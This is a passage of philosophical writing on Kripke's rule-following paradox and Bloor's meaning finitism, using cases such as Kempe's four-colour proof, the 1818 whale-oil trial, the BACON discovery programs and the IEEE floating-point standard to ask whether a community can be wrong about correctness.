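Kripke's sceptic says that no fact about the woman who answers 125 makes it true that she meant addition by "+" and not quus. Kripke calls a reply "straight" if it finds such a fact. He thinks Wittgenstein instead offers a "sceptical solution", which concedes that there is no such fact and explains why people can still talk about meaning.

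The model is David Hume's treatment of causes. Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that nobody who watches one billiard ball strike another ever observes a power that forces the second ball to move. People repeatedly see one event follow the other and come to expect it. He thought they could still talk about causes, but that such talk rests on this expectation rather than on an observed power.

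Kripke does the same for meaning. He asks when people are entitled to say that a child means addition and what use it is to them to say so, instead of what would make it true. A teacher may say it once the child's answers agree with his own often enough and her mistakes are of an ordinary kind. If she answers 126 to 68 + 57, he will think she has slipped, but if she answers 5 and defends it, and does the same with other large numbers, he will stop saying that she means addition. The child may say it of herself when she feels confident that she can go on to new sums, but other people may overrule her. Saying that someone can add is useful because it tells others that they can rely on him, as a shopper who asks for five apples relies on the grocer to count as she does.

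For Kripke, it is a brute fact that people agree about sums, and this agreement entitles us to say that they all mean addition. This reverses the usual explanation, which is that people agree because they all mean addition. Without the agreement, there would be no point in talking about people meaning addition.

Bloor could accept nearly all of this, since he too starts from training, shared reactions and correction. But they differ because Kripke says his account should not be confused with a theory that defines the right answer to a sum as the one nearly everyone would give. That theory would be a straight solution, because it would name a fact that makes answers right, though a fact about the community instead of the individual. Kripke thinks it would be open to at least some of his earlier objections to theories about individuals.

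Bloor offers a positive theory of what rules are. For him, "+2" exists as an institution, and a person who means "+2" has a place in it, much as a disc that counts as a pound has a place in a system of money. In *T. S. Kuhn and the Sociology of Science*, Bloor admits that terms for social things describe a reality that is "strangely intangible and elusive", and he sets out to explain why. Kripke and Bloor both noticed that we fail to find the meaning of a rule when we look for it in the mind or on the page. Kripke concluded that there is no fact about what a rule means, while Bloor concluded that there is a fact of an unusual kind, which consists in people's references to one another's references.

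### Can an institution supply the missing fact?

Kusch returned to the debate between Bloor and Lynch in "Rule-Scepticism and the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge" (2004). He argued that Bloor was wrong to reject Kripke's scepticism and that finitism does not answer it, but that the Strong Programme's causal sociology survives. Bloor and Sharrock each responded.

Kripke's objections to one kind of straight solution show why a sceptic may not be satisfied with institutions. Suppose someone says that the woman meant addition because she was disposed to answer 125. Kripke replies that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She may also be disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. And the sceptic wants to know why she ought to answer 125, which a disposition to give that answer doesn't explain.

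The same three objections can be raised against the community. It will not last long enough for its members to read every number either, but a finitist accepts this, because he never thought the rule extended beyond the cases to which people have applied it. He can also say something about "ought", because the institution includes people's habits of treating answers as right and wrong, of objecting and giving way, and these give him more to work with than one woman's inclination to say a number. Mistakes are the hardest of the three for him. If everybody forgot to carry in the same place and nobody ever noticed, it is not obvious how he could distinguish the mistake from the rule.

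The sceptic can also adapt his example by defining a version of quus that gives the ordinary sum up to some number larger than any that human beings have ever added, and 5 beyond it. Every sum anyone has done and every correction any teacher has made fit this function as well as they fit addition. The sceptic can then ask what makes it true that *we* mean addition. Bloor could point to what people are now disposed to accept and reject, but he would then have to answer Kripke's objections to dispositional accounts of meaning. Or he could say that nothing has settled the matter yet, although all of us will in fact go on as usual. The second answer is the properly finitist one, but it concedes the sceptic's point that nothing so far makes it true that we mean addition.

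Kusch therefore seems right that finitism does not refute the sceptic. The finitist and the sceptic both accept that past use does not determine future use, but they disagree about how much follows from this. The sceptic was looking for a fact that would fix every application in advance, and the finitist denies that people ever had or needed one. This still leaves room for Bloor's positive theory. "She means addition" can be true in the same way as "she is a member of the club", because of how people treat her and what they expect of her, rather than because something already fixes the answer to every future sum.

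Some commentators had already placed Bloor near Kripke. Rodin, in *The Rule-Following Problem and Wittgenstein's Place in Sociology Studies*, finds a role for the sceptical reading in Bloor's sociology. Tyfield says the Edinburgh school's inspiration might be more accurately called "Kripkenstein" than "Wittgenstein", using the common nickname for the Wittgenstein of Kripke's book. He adds, though, that the two arguments differ in important respects.

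It is easier to see why the causal sociology survives. A sociologist can still ask how training, precedent and interest led a bookkeeper to class a new roof as an improvement, and Kripke's sceptic disputes none of this. He might object that the sociologist's own words, such as "interest", have no fixed meaning either, but under the sceptical solution she may use them on the same terms as everyone else. His argument even helps the symmetry tenet, because if there are no facts about meaning, they cannot cause people to write 1002.

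Sharrock (2004) called his response to Kusch *No Case to Answer*, which is the submission a defence lawyer makes in an English court when the prosecution's evidence would not justify a conviction even if nobody challenged it. The title suits the position he and Button had taken five years earlier, that the puzzle about getting from the examples to the next application is malformed. If they are right, the sceptic has not raised a doubt, and there is nothing for Bloor to refute or for Kusch to concede. This would be the neatest outcome, but it depends on the internal-relation view, and Sharrock has as much difficulty as anyone else with a pupil who agrees that rules and applications are internally related and then writes 1004.

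### How much of this is Wittgenstein?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke said he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of the way he put it. Most commentators agree that the paradox is in the *Philosophical Investigations*, but few find the sceptical solution there. Wittgenstein blames the paradox on a misunderstanding in the same remark in which he states it, which suggests that he did not accept its conclusion.

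That supports Bloor against Kripke, as does Wittgenstein's description of rule-following as a matter of customs and institutions. But Bloor's theory is meant to explain things, and Wittgenstein says in remark 109 that philosophers may not advance any kind of theory and that description must replace explanation. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock cite remark 654, where he says it is a mistake to look for an explanation when we ought to say that "this language-game is played".

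Bloor can reply that Wittgenstein was restricting philosophy and had no reason to forbid sociology, just as he had no reason to forbid botanists from explaining why leaves are green. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The theory is now a sociologist's, built from Wittgenstein's ideas for a purpose that Wittgenstein did not share. Lynch's title, "Extending Wittgenstein", would then fairly describe what Bloor did.

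Collin goes further and argues that Wittgenstein's remarks conflict with the Strong Programme. In remark 242, Wittgenstein says that people can communicate in a language only if they agree in judgements as well as in definitions. What we call "measuring", for instance, depends partly on getting fairly constant results. If ten people measured a table and got ten wildly different lengths, we would doubt that they were measuring it. Collin infers that a term has no determinate meaning unless people come close to agreeing on its use. But the Strong Programme treats scientific controversies as the best places to see how science works, and Collin questions whether Wittgenstein could allow for that much disagreement.

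The remark is compatible with controversies of the kind Bloor studied, since mathematicians could quarrel over the hollow cube only because they agreed about so much else. But Collin's point is a reason not to treat that quarrel as typical. Wittgenstein was struck by how seldom people disagree in mathematics about whether someone has followed a rule. A sociologist who learns mostly from disputes may come to think that people negotiate every application of a word, when in most cases they see nothing to negotiate.

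## If the community settles what is correct, can the community be wrong?

If everybody forgot to carry at the same place in a sum, a finitist would have trouble distinguishing the mistake from the rule. Something similar has happened in mathematics. In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method failed. We now say that the proof was faulty even while mathematicians accepted it.

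John McDowell thinks communitarians cannot explain such cases. They say that a solitary person has no standard of correctness because whatever seems right to her is right. In a passage that *Normativity and Community* quotes, McDowell replies that a community is in the same position, because whatever applications it approves will seem to it to fit its understanding of the word. He therefore applies Wittgenstein's remark about the solitary speaker to the group: "whatever is going to seem right to us is right", which means that here we can't talk about "right".

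Kusch endorses Donna Summerfield's reply that every individual in a community can distinguish what seems correct to her from what is correct, which an isolated individual cannot do. The pupil who writes 1004 is wrong by his classmates' standard, and each classmate could be wrong by the standard of the rest. Summerfield suspects that the objection treats the community as one enormous person to whom things seem right, whereas only its members have impressions, which they can compare.

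This shows that communitarians can distinguish seeming right from being right. But the distinction doesn't explain how Kempe's proof could be wrong while everyone accepted it, because no member then differed from the others. Collin quotes a partial answer from Wittgenstein, that false moves can exist only as exceptions, because if they became the rule, the game in which they were false would no longer exist. If everyone always wrote 1004 after 1000, they would be following a different rule. That is plausible for a permanent habit, but not for one long proof that nobody has checked carefully enough. To account for such a proof, a finitist has to say what it means for a community to "settle" what is correct.

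### Three ways of settling it

The claim that the community settles what is correct can be read in three ways. On the majority reading, an application is correct if most members accept it now. On the outcome reading, it is correct if it survives as people go on correcting one another. On the standards reading, it is correct if it meets the standards that members appeal to when they criticise each other, including when one of them criticises the majority. Kusch accepts Margaret Gilbert's definition of a social rule, which suits the standards reading. On her definition, people who follow a social rule regularly do a certain thing, treat doing it as a "standard of criticism", and believe that each member has a claim on all the others to do it. Members can still have that claim on one another even if most of them have ignored it on some occasion.

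A dispute about whales shows how much depends on the choice. In 1818 a New York State law provided for the inspection of "fish oils". An inspector, James Maurice, demanded his fee from the merchant Samuel Judd for three casks of whale oil. Judd refused to pay, saying that whales are not fish, and the matter went to court. Linnaeus had taken whales out of the class of fishes in 1758, and the naturalist Samuel Latham Mitchill testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. The jury found for Maurice after fifteen minutes. The state soon changed the law to exempt whale oil, but Judd still had to pay. *On Whales and Fish* (Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, 2020) reports the judge's reasoning that the law would not have needed changing unless its old wording had covered whale oil.

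On the majority reading, whales were fish in 1818 and are not fish now. Dupré comes close to this view in *Are Whales Fish?* He argues that scientists cannot have discovered that whales aren't fish, because "fish" is not a scientific category. A shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. One lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen from the water through its gills, and Dupré doubts that losing them would stop it being a fish. He thinks people wrongly supposed that science required them to stop calling whales fish. But he also thinks whales are no longer fish, because educated speakers now so consistently refuse to call them that.

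The majority reading makes the jurors right, but it leaves Mitchill with no argument. If "fish" simply meant whatever most people call fish, he would have contradicted himself by admitting that most New Yorkers called whales fish while denying that whales were fish. Yet he could consistently say both. Dupré accepts the present use of the word but criticises the reasons that led people to it, so he too has standards besides the majority's verdict.

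On the outcome reading, the jurors were wrong, although they could not have known it. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña discuss a similar view held by Henry Jackman, who thinks that later use can make earlier applications mistaken. Jackman imagines islanders whose word "ave" covers birds, the only flying things they know. If they first see an aeroplane in the air, they call it an ave and conclude that not all aves are alive. If they first see one parked, they decide that it isn't an ave and later conclude that things other than aves can fly. Either way, they do not think they have changed the word's meaning. On the outcome reading, if an islander had guessed a generation earlier that a flying machine would be an ave, whether the guess was right depends on whether the first plane was seen in the air or parked.

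Finitists can welcome the story, but they can't adopt the outcome reading as it stands, because they hold that every application remains open to revision, so there is no final outcome. Many biologists now prefer groups that include all the descendants of a common ancestor, and any such group that contains both sharks and salmon also contains whales and human beings. If ordinary speakers ever came to use "fish" for such a group, the New York jury would turn out to have been right. Mitchill would too, since whales and human beings would equally be fish.

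On the standards reading, we have to look at what people in 1818 could appeal to. In *Cetacean semantics*, Phillips argues that the court had to decide what "fish oil" meant in the law, and that this did not depend on whether whales are fish. Merchants never sold whale oil as fish oil, and one said the two were as different as molasses and sugar. If the law used the merchants' terms, the jury got it wrong, and we can say so without relying on zoology or hindsight. Maurice's lawyer answered that laws address the whole public and use words as the public does. The philosopher William Whewell took a similar view in 1840, writing that we must not call whales fish when discussing their internal structure, but may when discussing the whale fishery, because they live in water and people catch them much as they catch other fish.

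This reading gives finitists their best account of how a majority can be wrong. It also fits Kempe's proof. Mathematicians in 1879 already required a proof about all maps to work for every map, and Heawood used that standard to show that Kempe's proof failed. Computer proof checkers also need no new standard to find errors in proofs that mathematicians had accepted.

Yet applying a standard is itself an application that other people may accept or reject. If Heawood's colleagues had all looked at his map and insisted that Kempe's method worked on it, most of us would say that Heawood was still right. A finitist can say so too, because he shares Heawood's standard and can judge the imaginary colleagues by it. But he cannot say that Heawood would be right regardless of what anybody, ourselves included, ever accepted. McDowell wanted correctness to be independent of *us* as well, and the standards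 reading does not provide that.

### What can we say about the earlier speakers?

The philosopher Mark Sainsbury found a dilemma in the whale case. If New Yorkers in 1818 meant what we mean by "fish", they were wrong, although they were following the established use of the word. If they meant something else, they were not disagreeing with us, or with Mitchill. Finitism offers a way to avoid both conclusions. The jurors and Mitchill agreed about cod, herring and sharks, but disagreed about how to apply the same word to whales. Their disagreement was real, even if their earlier uses of the word had not settled whether it applied to whales. *Conceptual Change in Perspective* reaches a compatible conclusion by another route, arguing that whether earlier speakers count as saying the same thing as we do depends on our perspective.

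So a finitist can say that the jurors classed whales by a reasonable standard of their time, and that he would class them differently. But he can also say that a juror who thought whales breathed through gills was wrong in 1818, even if the whole city agreed, because people had a settled way of recognising gills and anybody who examined a whale would have found none. Communities often make mistakes of this kind because they accept things without looking. It is much harder to say that a community is wrong when its members have looked, know the relevant facts, and still classify the thing differently from us.

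### Truth and correspondence with the facts

Kusch has defended finitism by working out its consequences for truth. In *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, he holds that claims that evidence justifies a belief are true relative to the precedents a group has accepted and the negotiations through which it applies them. More generally, groups may develop a language in different ways, and there is no neutral position from which any one of these ways is absolutely correct.

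Kusch distinguishes what makes a claim possible from what the claim says, so on his account speakers are not always talking about their communities. A woman needs lungs to say that it is raining, but she isn't talking about her lungs. Similarly, she needs accepted precedents to say that whales are fish, but she is talking about whales, which is why an opinion poll could not have refuted Mitchill.

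The precedents are true relative to earlier precedents, and those to earlier ones. Kusch admits that this is an infinite regress but denies that it does any harm. People judge by the precedents they have, and historians can trace these back without ever reaching a first one. He is right as long as the regress only describes where our standards came from. It would be vicious if people had to justify every earlier judgement before they could make a new one, but they plainly don't.

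Bloor challenges the more familiar idea that a true statement corresponds with the facts. The philosopher Karl Popper defended it with a formula from the logician Alfred Tarski: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Popper thought this made truth absolute, meaning that it does not depend on anybody's assumptions. Bloor replies that scientists need a shared standard of agreement before they can say that a theory corresponds with the facts. Tarski's formula does not convey such a standard, as Kuhn's textbook table does, because it repeats the same words on both sides.

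Bloor shows that scientists need conventions to *test* whether a theory fits the facts. Popper could accept this and still deny that truth depends on conventions. If a theory predicts that a rod will expand by 2.6 millimetres and it expands by 2.7, the prediction is off by 0.1 millimetres, whether or not physicists decide to tolerate the gap. But Tarski's formula does not refute finitism either. Judd and Maurice could both have agreed that "whales are fish" is true if and only if whales are fish, and still have gone to court over whether whales are fish.

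### Does finitism refute itself?

If there is no absolute standard, there may seem to be no reason to believe finitism. The simplest objection is that a theory which explains every belief by its social context must explain itself the same way. Tyfield considers this too quick, since sociologists can accept that their own theories have social causes. As he reads the Edinburgh school, its members grant that beliefs are true or false but hold that we can never know which, because we cannot step outside our beliefs to compare them with the world. They therefore leave truth out of their explanations. Tyfield argues that people who cannot appeal to truth or falsity have no grounds for choosing between a claim and its denial, and so cannot make rational judgements or give reasons. Barnes, however, described one of his own books as crammed with reasons.

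This argument rests on a confusion between explaining a belief and holding one. A historian can use the testimony and local politics to explain why the New York jurors sided with Maurice, without deciding whether whales are fish. Symmetry is a rule only for her explanations, so the jurors can still ask whether whales are fish, and so can she on another occasion. Bloor's relativism also denies less than Tyfield supposes. Bloor rejects absolute knowledge, which he defines, in a passage Kusch quotes, as "perfect, unchanging, and unqualified by limitations of time, space, and perspective". People can know that whales suckle their young without knowing it absolutely, and they can use what they know as a reason.

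Finitism can apply to itself, because the claim that every application is open to revision may itself be open to revision. But finitists give up the ability to say that a reader who understands their reasons and rejects them has violated a standard binding on every possible thinker.

Shahram Shahryari accused Bloor of another inconsistency, which Collin examined in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective* in 2022. Bloor criticises philosophers for using two kinds of explanation, rational and social, but he also says that only the social kind exists. Collin sees no contradiction, because biologists can likewise deny that mermaids exist without including them in their zoology. Collin's own objection is that Wittgenstein's argument about correctness does not show what causes scientists' beliefs. This leaves a gap in the case for the Strong Programme but does not make finitism contradictory.

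In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian attacks relativism about justification, which he takes to be the view that there are no absolute facts about what justifies a belief, and that there are many systems for justifying beliefs, none more correct than the others. So when a relativist says "Otto's belief in ghosts is unjustified", he must mean "According to the system I accept, Otto's belief in ghosts is unjustified". Boghossian objects that the longer sentence no longer implies that Otto *ought* not to believe in ghosts. It only reports what follows from a system, just as an atheist can report what canon law forbids without telling anyone to obey it.

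Kusch agrees that the two sentences have different uses, but denies that SSK has to translate one into the other. As with whales and fish, the accepted precedents make the claim about Otto possible without being part of it. This reply succeeds, but his second argument is less convincing. He argues that Boghossian's objection would count equally against absolutists, because they also have a system and would have to mention it. But absolutists think their system describes facts that hold independently of it, so they don't need to mention it, just as a geographer can say that Paris is in France without mentioning her atlas.

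Kusch also denies that relativists consider all systems equally valid. Barnes and Bloor rejected that idea in 1982, though in the same article they saw "no sense" in calling some standards really rational, as distinct from locally accepted. This does not commit them to regarding all standards as equally good, though a critic may think it does. Two currencies are not worth the same just because there is no exchange rate between them. A relativist who declared all systems equal would also be claiming the neutral position he says nobody has.

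Boghossian tests relativism on the case of Cardinal Bellarmine, who in 1615 preferred Scripture to Copernicus on whether the Earth moves. Boghossian thinks it would have been arbitrary for Bellarmine to make Scripture a basic authority about the heavens, since he trusted his eyes when he saw the Sun shining. Kusch answers that it was not arbitrary at the time, because in the dominant physics the heavens followed different laws from the Earth, and nobody could yet observe the Earth's motion.

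A finitist can agree with Kusch about Bellarmine's reasoning and still say that the Earth was moving in 1615. The finitist is applying his own standards, which cover the past as well as the present. But he cannot justify those standards to Bellarmine without relying on them. Boghossian thinks that people are entitled to rely on their own system until they have good reason to doubt it. Bloor replies that, by this principle, Bellarmine was entitled to rely on his own system too.

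### What if nature settles the new cases?

Realists offer a different explanation of how a whole community can be wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam popularized the view that people who talked about water before anyone knew chemistry were referring to whatever had the same underlying nature as the liquid in their rivers. That nature turned out to be H₂O. A liquid with a different composition would not have been water, even if everyone had drunk it and called it water. If words can refer to kinds in this way, the nature of the kind determines whether a word applies to a new case before anyone considers it.

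"Fish" is a poor test of this view if Dupré is right that there is no such kind. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña offer a better one, the word "dead". Doctors used to pronounce some people dead who actually had severe catalepsy, in which the body becomes rigid and unresponsive, and their families buried them. Everyone who called these people dead was mistaken, even if they met the tests of the time. The legal philosopher Michael Moore explains that our ancestors intended to refer to death itself, whatever its nature, and changed their tests as they learned more about it.

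Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña contrast "dead" with "fruit". In 1893 the United States Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables for customs purposes, although it knew botanists call them fruits. Few people think either the court or the botanists were wrong, because both uses are legitimate. People once used "fish" more like "fruit", but now use it more like "dead", partly because they see whales as intelligent animals that nobody should hunt. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think this change is why the verdict of 1818 can seem both reasonable and wrong.

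Finitists can answer that the difference between the two words is itself social. Shoppers ignore botanists about tomatoes and mourners defer to doctors about death, but nothing in the tomato or the body makes them do so. If reference depends on shared standards, as Bloor argues, people can refer to water or death only because they maintain a practice of correcting their first impressions to fit the nature of the thing.

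The nature of the thing may also leave the community a choice. Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. Ventilators separated these events. The American model law on death now accepts either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or the irreversible loss of all brain function. A realist may say that doctors were discovering what death had always been. A finitist will say that doctors had to decide, like the islanders who saw their first aeroplane, because earlier speakers had never needed to choose. The finitist's description seems better here, since two people can agree about everything happening in a patient's body and still disagree about whether the patient is dead.

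The catalepsy cases favour the realist. Suppose a man wakes in his coffin and dies there, and nobody ever opens it. At his funeral everybody accepted that he was dead, and nobody ever corrected them, but he was alive. If an application of a concept becomes correct only when people accept it, and stays correct until they revise it, the finitist has to say that the man was dead at his funeral. The finitist can avoid this by pointing out that the mourners' practice treated the condition of the body as decisive, so their collective acceptance was mistaken by their own standard.

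That answer is right, but it limits the theory. The community settles which facts count, and in a case like this one those facts then settle whether the concept applies before anybody responds. The finitist can still insist that people might change which facts count, as they did with the ventilator. Arithmetic is harder for both sides because "+2" offers no physical evidence to examine, such as a body. The closest equivalent is a calculation that people can repeat or give to a machine.

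## Do computers that find laws or check proofs refute the social account?

A pocket calculator shows 125 for 68 + 57 even when nobody is there to influence the answer. If machines can get things right without a community, perhaps communities matter less to correctness than finitists think. In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak made an argument of this kind against the Strong Programme, citing programs that he thought had discovered laws of nature.

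Slezak's article, *Scientific Discovery by Computer as Empirical Refutation of the Strong Programme*, appeared in *Social Studies of Science* with replies from sociologists, philosophers and psychologists. The Strong Programme holds that social causes help to explain true beliefs as well as false ones. Slezak's evidence against it was BACON, a series of programs by Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Zytkow and Herbert Simon that search for a formula to fit a table of numbers. A program has no class interests, career or rivals. Slezak argued that if it can still get from data to a true law, social causes are unnecessary and the Strong Programme has been refuted by experiment.

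### From distances to a law

BACON's best-known result is Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, which connects a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) with the time it takes to orbit (P). The program looks for a combination of D and P that is the same for every planet, using only a few rules of thumb. When two quantities increase together, it forms their ratio. When one increases as the other decreases, it forms their product. When a quantity stays nearly constant, it reports a law.

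The table gives distances as multiples of the Earth's distance, and times in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.2408 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P increase together, so the program forms D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P². The values of D³/P² are 1.000, 1.000 and 1.001, so the search ends.

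Slezak was right that nothing in these steps depends on who runs the program. But somebody has to decide whether 1.001 is close enough to 1.000. Heeffer notes in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a critical study of BACON, that later versions of the program have an adjustable margin for this. He also lists the distances that Kepler used in 1618. With those, D³/P² is about 1.007 for Mercury and 0.991 for Saturn, so the program would need a margin of roughly one per cent to find the law in Kepler's figures.

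With that margin, BACON would treat Jupiter's extra thousandth as noise. A physicist who knows Isaac Newton's more general version of the law would not, because that version includes the planet's mass, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the mass of the Sun. Kuhn asked what makes an agreement between theory and measurement reasonable, and BACON decides this using a margin that the user can change.

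### BACON on a desert island

The sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied how physicists repeat one another's experiments, criticised BACON in *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge* (1989). If the program were alone on a desert island, it would lack people to choose its data.

On the island, BACON would have a good view of the sky, but somebody would still have to pick out the planets from the stars, leave out the Moon, and decide to record distances and times, the columns headed D and P, instead of colours and brightness. Even the column for distance from the Sun depends on the result of an earlier dispute, because someone who didn't think the planets go round the Sun would have little reason to include it. Like Defoe's Crusoe, BACON would arrive with skills it got from other people, but unlike Crusoe, it could not look around and decide what was worth counting.

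In *Simulating What?*, Collins (2011) calls BACON's contribution the "calculating bit that sits in the middle" of a discovery. Before the calculation, a scientist has to separate data from noise, and afterwards judge what her contemporaries will find credible. Collins's example is Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron with drops of oil. Millikan believed that charge comes in whole units and set aside measurements that did not fit. A rival had results that pointed to fractions of a unit, and according to Collins, Millikan did too. But Millikan judged correctly that data sorted his way would convince other physicists.

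This shows that BACON does only part of what Kepler did, but it is weaker evidence that the rest is *social*. When Millikan discarded a drop, he may have been thinking about his colleagues or about draughts and dust. Collins treats these considerations as inseparable, because scientists learn from other scientists what a bad measurement looks like. Millikan did learn this way, but people also learn long division from others, and Slezak could reply that the origin of a skill explains little about why it gives a particular result.

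Augustine Brannigan, another contributor to the exchange, had a more radical objection. Downes explains in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* that Brannigan had argued in 1981 that acceptance by the relevant group is part of what makes something a discovery. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, but on Brannigan's account it became a significant discovery only when biologists had developed a context for it. By this standard BACON discovered nothing, because astronomers had already accepted Kepler's law for more than three centuries and the program's output didn't change anyone's view.

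Brannigan's view fits the word "discovery", which names a status people grant, as "counterexample" does on Bloor's account of the hollow cube. But the law's truth doesn't depend on that status, since Jupiter took nearly twelve years to orbit the Sun before anyone accepted any claim about it. Slezak could therefore stop using the word "discovery" without giving up his argument.

### What the programs were meant to show

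Simon's own aim was to explain how discoverers think. He wrote that his group's programs started from essentially the same initial conditions as the human discoverers and made the same discoveries. He took this as evidence that a few ordinary problem-solving methods are enough to explain discovery, without appeal to genius.

He also acknowledged, according to Downes, that BACON did not deal with where data come from. With Deepak Kulkarni he wrote another program, KEKADA, to model how scientists plan experiments. It follows the biochemist Hans Krebs's work on the ornithine cycle, the series of reactions by which the liver makes urea. KEKADA represents one mind, but Downes objects that Krebs did not make this discovery alone. For much of the time his assistant Kurt Henseleit did all the experiments and kept the notes, while Krebs worked on theory.

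Downes also concedes that programmers could in principle model two researchers who combine their results. This matters because Slezak's argument conflated being mechanical with not being social. A successful program may show that a process is mechanical, but the process could still be social, since a mechanical model could include colleagues who argue with one another.

Slezak replied in the same issue that his critics were defending a much weaker thesis than the one he had attacked. Nobody had denied that people write programs and collect data, or that scientists work in institutions. He had attacked the Strong Programme's claim that social causes explain the *content* of scientific theories, and the fact that BACON had programmers does not explain why its formula contains D³ and not D².

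Bloor replied in the afterword to the 1991 edition of *Knowledge and Social Imagery* that the Strong Programme had never claimed that social causes are the only ones, or that a social event must trigger every change of belief. In his view, the social component is always present, but it may be a background condition. He also saw no rivalry between sociology and cognitive science, because sociologists need some account of how individuals reason and learn, and programs like BACON might help supply one.

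This answers Slezak, but if the social component may be a background condition for any result, it is hard to see what experiment could count against it. The reply also makes the Strong Programme sound more modest than its case studies, in which politics and class interests shaped particular theories. Slezak's argument succeeds against anyone who says that a person could not get from Kepler's figures to Kepler's law without some social interest in the outcome. It has little force against meaning finitism, which is mainly about what makes an application correct. BACON can print D³/P² with no people around, but the finitist asks what makes the printout a law that fits the data, and the table, the margin of error and the meaning of "fits" all come from people.

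### Did the data give the law away?

Slezak's evidence holds only if BACON worked from real observations. Heeffer checked the inputs and found that it often had not. The first version, BACON.1, received data on only three imaginary planets, with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27. Its developers admitted that the figures "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly".

Three points are also too few to single out a law. Heeffer gives another formula that fits all of them:

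P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

For D = 4, this gives 2.93 + 5.67 − 0.6 = 8. The two formulas differ at the next planet, at a distance of 16, where Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the rival formula gives 69. Wittgenstein's pupil was in the same situation at 1000, since his examples also fitted two ways of going on. BACON.1 arrived at Kepler's law because its designers had given it rules that form ratios and products.

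Heeffer's other case is the sine law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one substance into another. BACON.4 received the sines of the angles instead of the angles themselves, so its users had already taken the hardest step. Its numbers were also unlike any available to the people who found the law. For centuries, the main authority was a table by the astronomer Ptolemy. For light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, he gave refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. The increases are 7.5, 7 and 6.5, and they keep shrinking by exactly half a degree to the end of the table.

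In Ptolemy's table, the refracted angle is always (33n − n²)/4, where n is the incoming angle divided by ten. Measurements never fit a formula this exactly, so somebody had adjusted the figures or calculated some of them. A program that treated the table as accurate should have reported this formula as the law. For an incoming angle of 80 degrees, the formula gives a refracted angle of 50 degrees, while the sine law gives about 48.

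Kepler noticed the same regularity in the medieval scholar Witelo's version of the table and concluded that Witelo had altered his measurements to make them orderly. BACON has no rule for checking whether its input is reliable. So Heeffer supports Collins's claim that judging the data is a large part of the work, though here one man made the judgement, against a table that scholars had trusted for centuries. Heeffer thinks a program that proposes and tests hypotheses, as Kepler did, would be a much better model of discovery, and he does not conclude that discovery is beyond computers.

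He also points out that a formula can fit the data without anyone counting it as a law. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances are close to 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The rule gives 19.6 for Uranus, close to the actual 19.2, but 38.8 for Neptune, which astronomers later found at 30.1. Kepler's law survived, partly because Newton connected it with gravitation and so with much else that physicists accepted. BACON's table did not include that connection, which is part of Hesse's network.

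### How should a computer subtract?

MacKenzie tested whether arithmetic, like finding a law, takes judgement. *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof* (1993) studies how engineers agreed on the arithmetic that computers use. Bloor had asked whether there could be an alternative mathematics, and MacKenzie found that computer designers had produced several alternative arithmetics and had to negotiate to agree on one.

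Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Most scientific work uses floating-point arithmetic, which represents a number as a few leading digits and a power, such as 3.14 × 10². In the 1970s manufacturers handled rounding and very small numbers differently, so the same program could give different answers on different machines. In 1977 a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers began work on a common standard.

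The fiercest disagreement was about numbers close to zero. On a decimal machine that keeps three digits and has no powers of ten below 10⁻⁹⁹, the smallest ordinary number is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹⁹. If x is 1.75 × 10⁻⁹⁹ and y is 1.50 × 10⁻⁹⁹, then x − y is exactly 0.25 × 10⁻⁹⁹, which is too small to be an ordinary number on this machine.

The Digital Equipment Corporation, whose computers many scientists used, wanted the machine to return 0. William Kahan, a mathematician at Berkeley who advised the chip maker Intel, wanted it to keep 0.25 × 10⁻⁹⁹ and accept the loss of a digit, a method called gradual underflow. Kahan's side pointed out that under Digital's method x − y can be 0 when x and y are different. A careful programmer might check that x and y differ, then divide by x − y, and still divide by zero. Digital's engineers answered that such cases are rare and that gradual underflow would make the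 hardware slower and more complicated. Both companies also had designs to protect. Digital commissioned an outside expert to examine the question, and he favoured gradual underflow. The committee adopted it, and the standard came out in 1985.

Both sides knew that 1.75 − 1.50 is 0.25, but they disagreed about which substitute a machine should give when it cannot hold the exact answer. One could therefore say, as Greiffenhagen and Sharrock say of Bloor's number wheel, that ordinary arithmetic was never in question. Kahan's argument relied on one of its laws, that x − y is 0 only when x equals y.

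But ordinary arithmetic could not settle the matter alone, because no machine of this kind can satisfy all its laws. For example, the order of addition can change the answer. On the three-digit machine, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. The committee had to decide which laws to keep and how much speed and money to give up for them. This result is modest, but a finitist would expect it when people extend "subtract" to a new kind of case.

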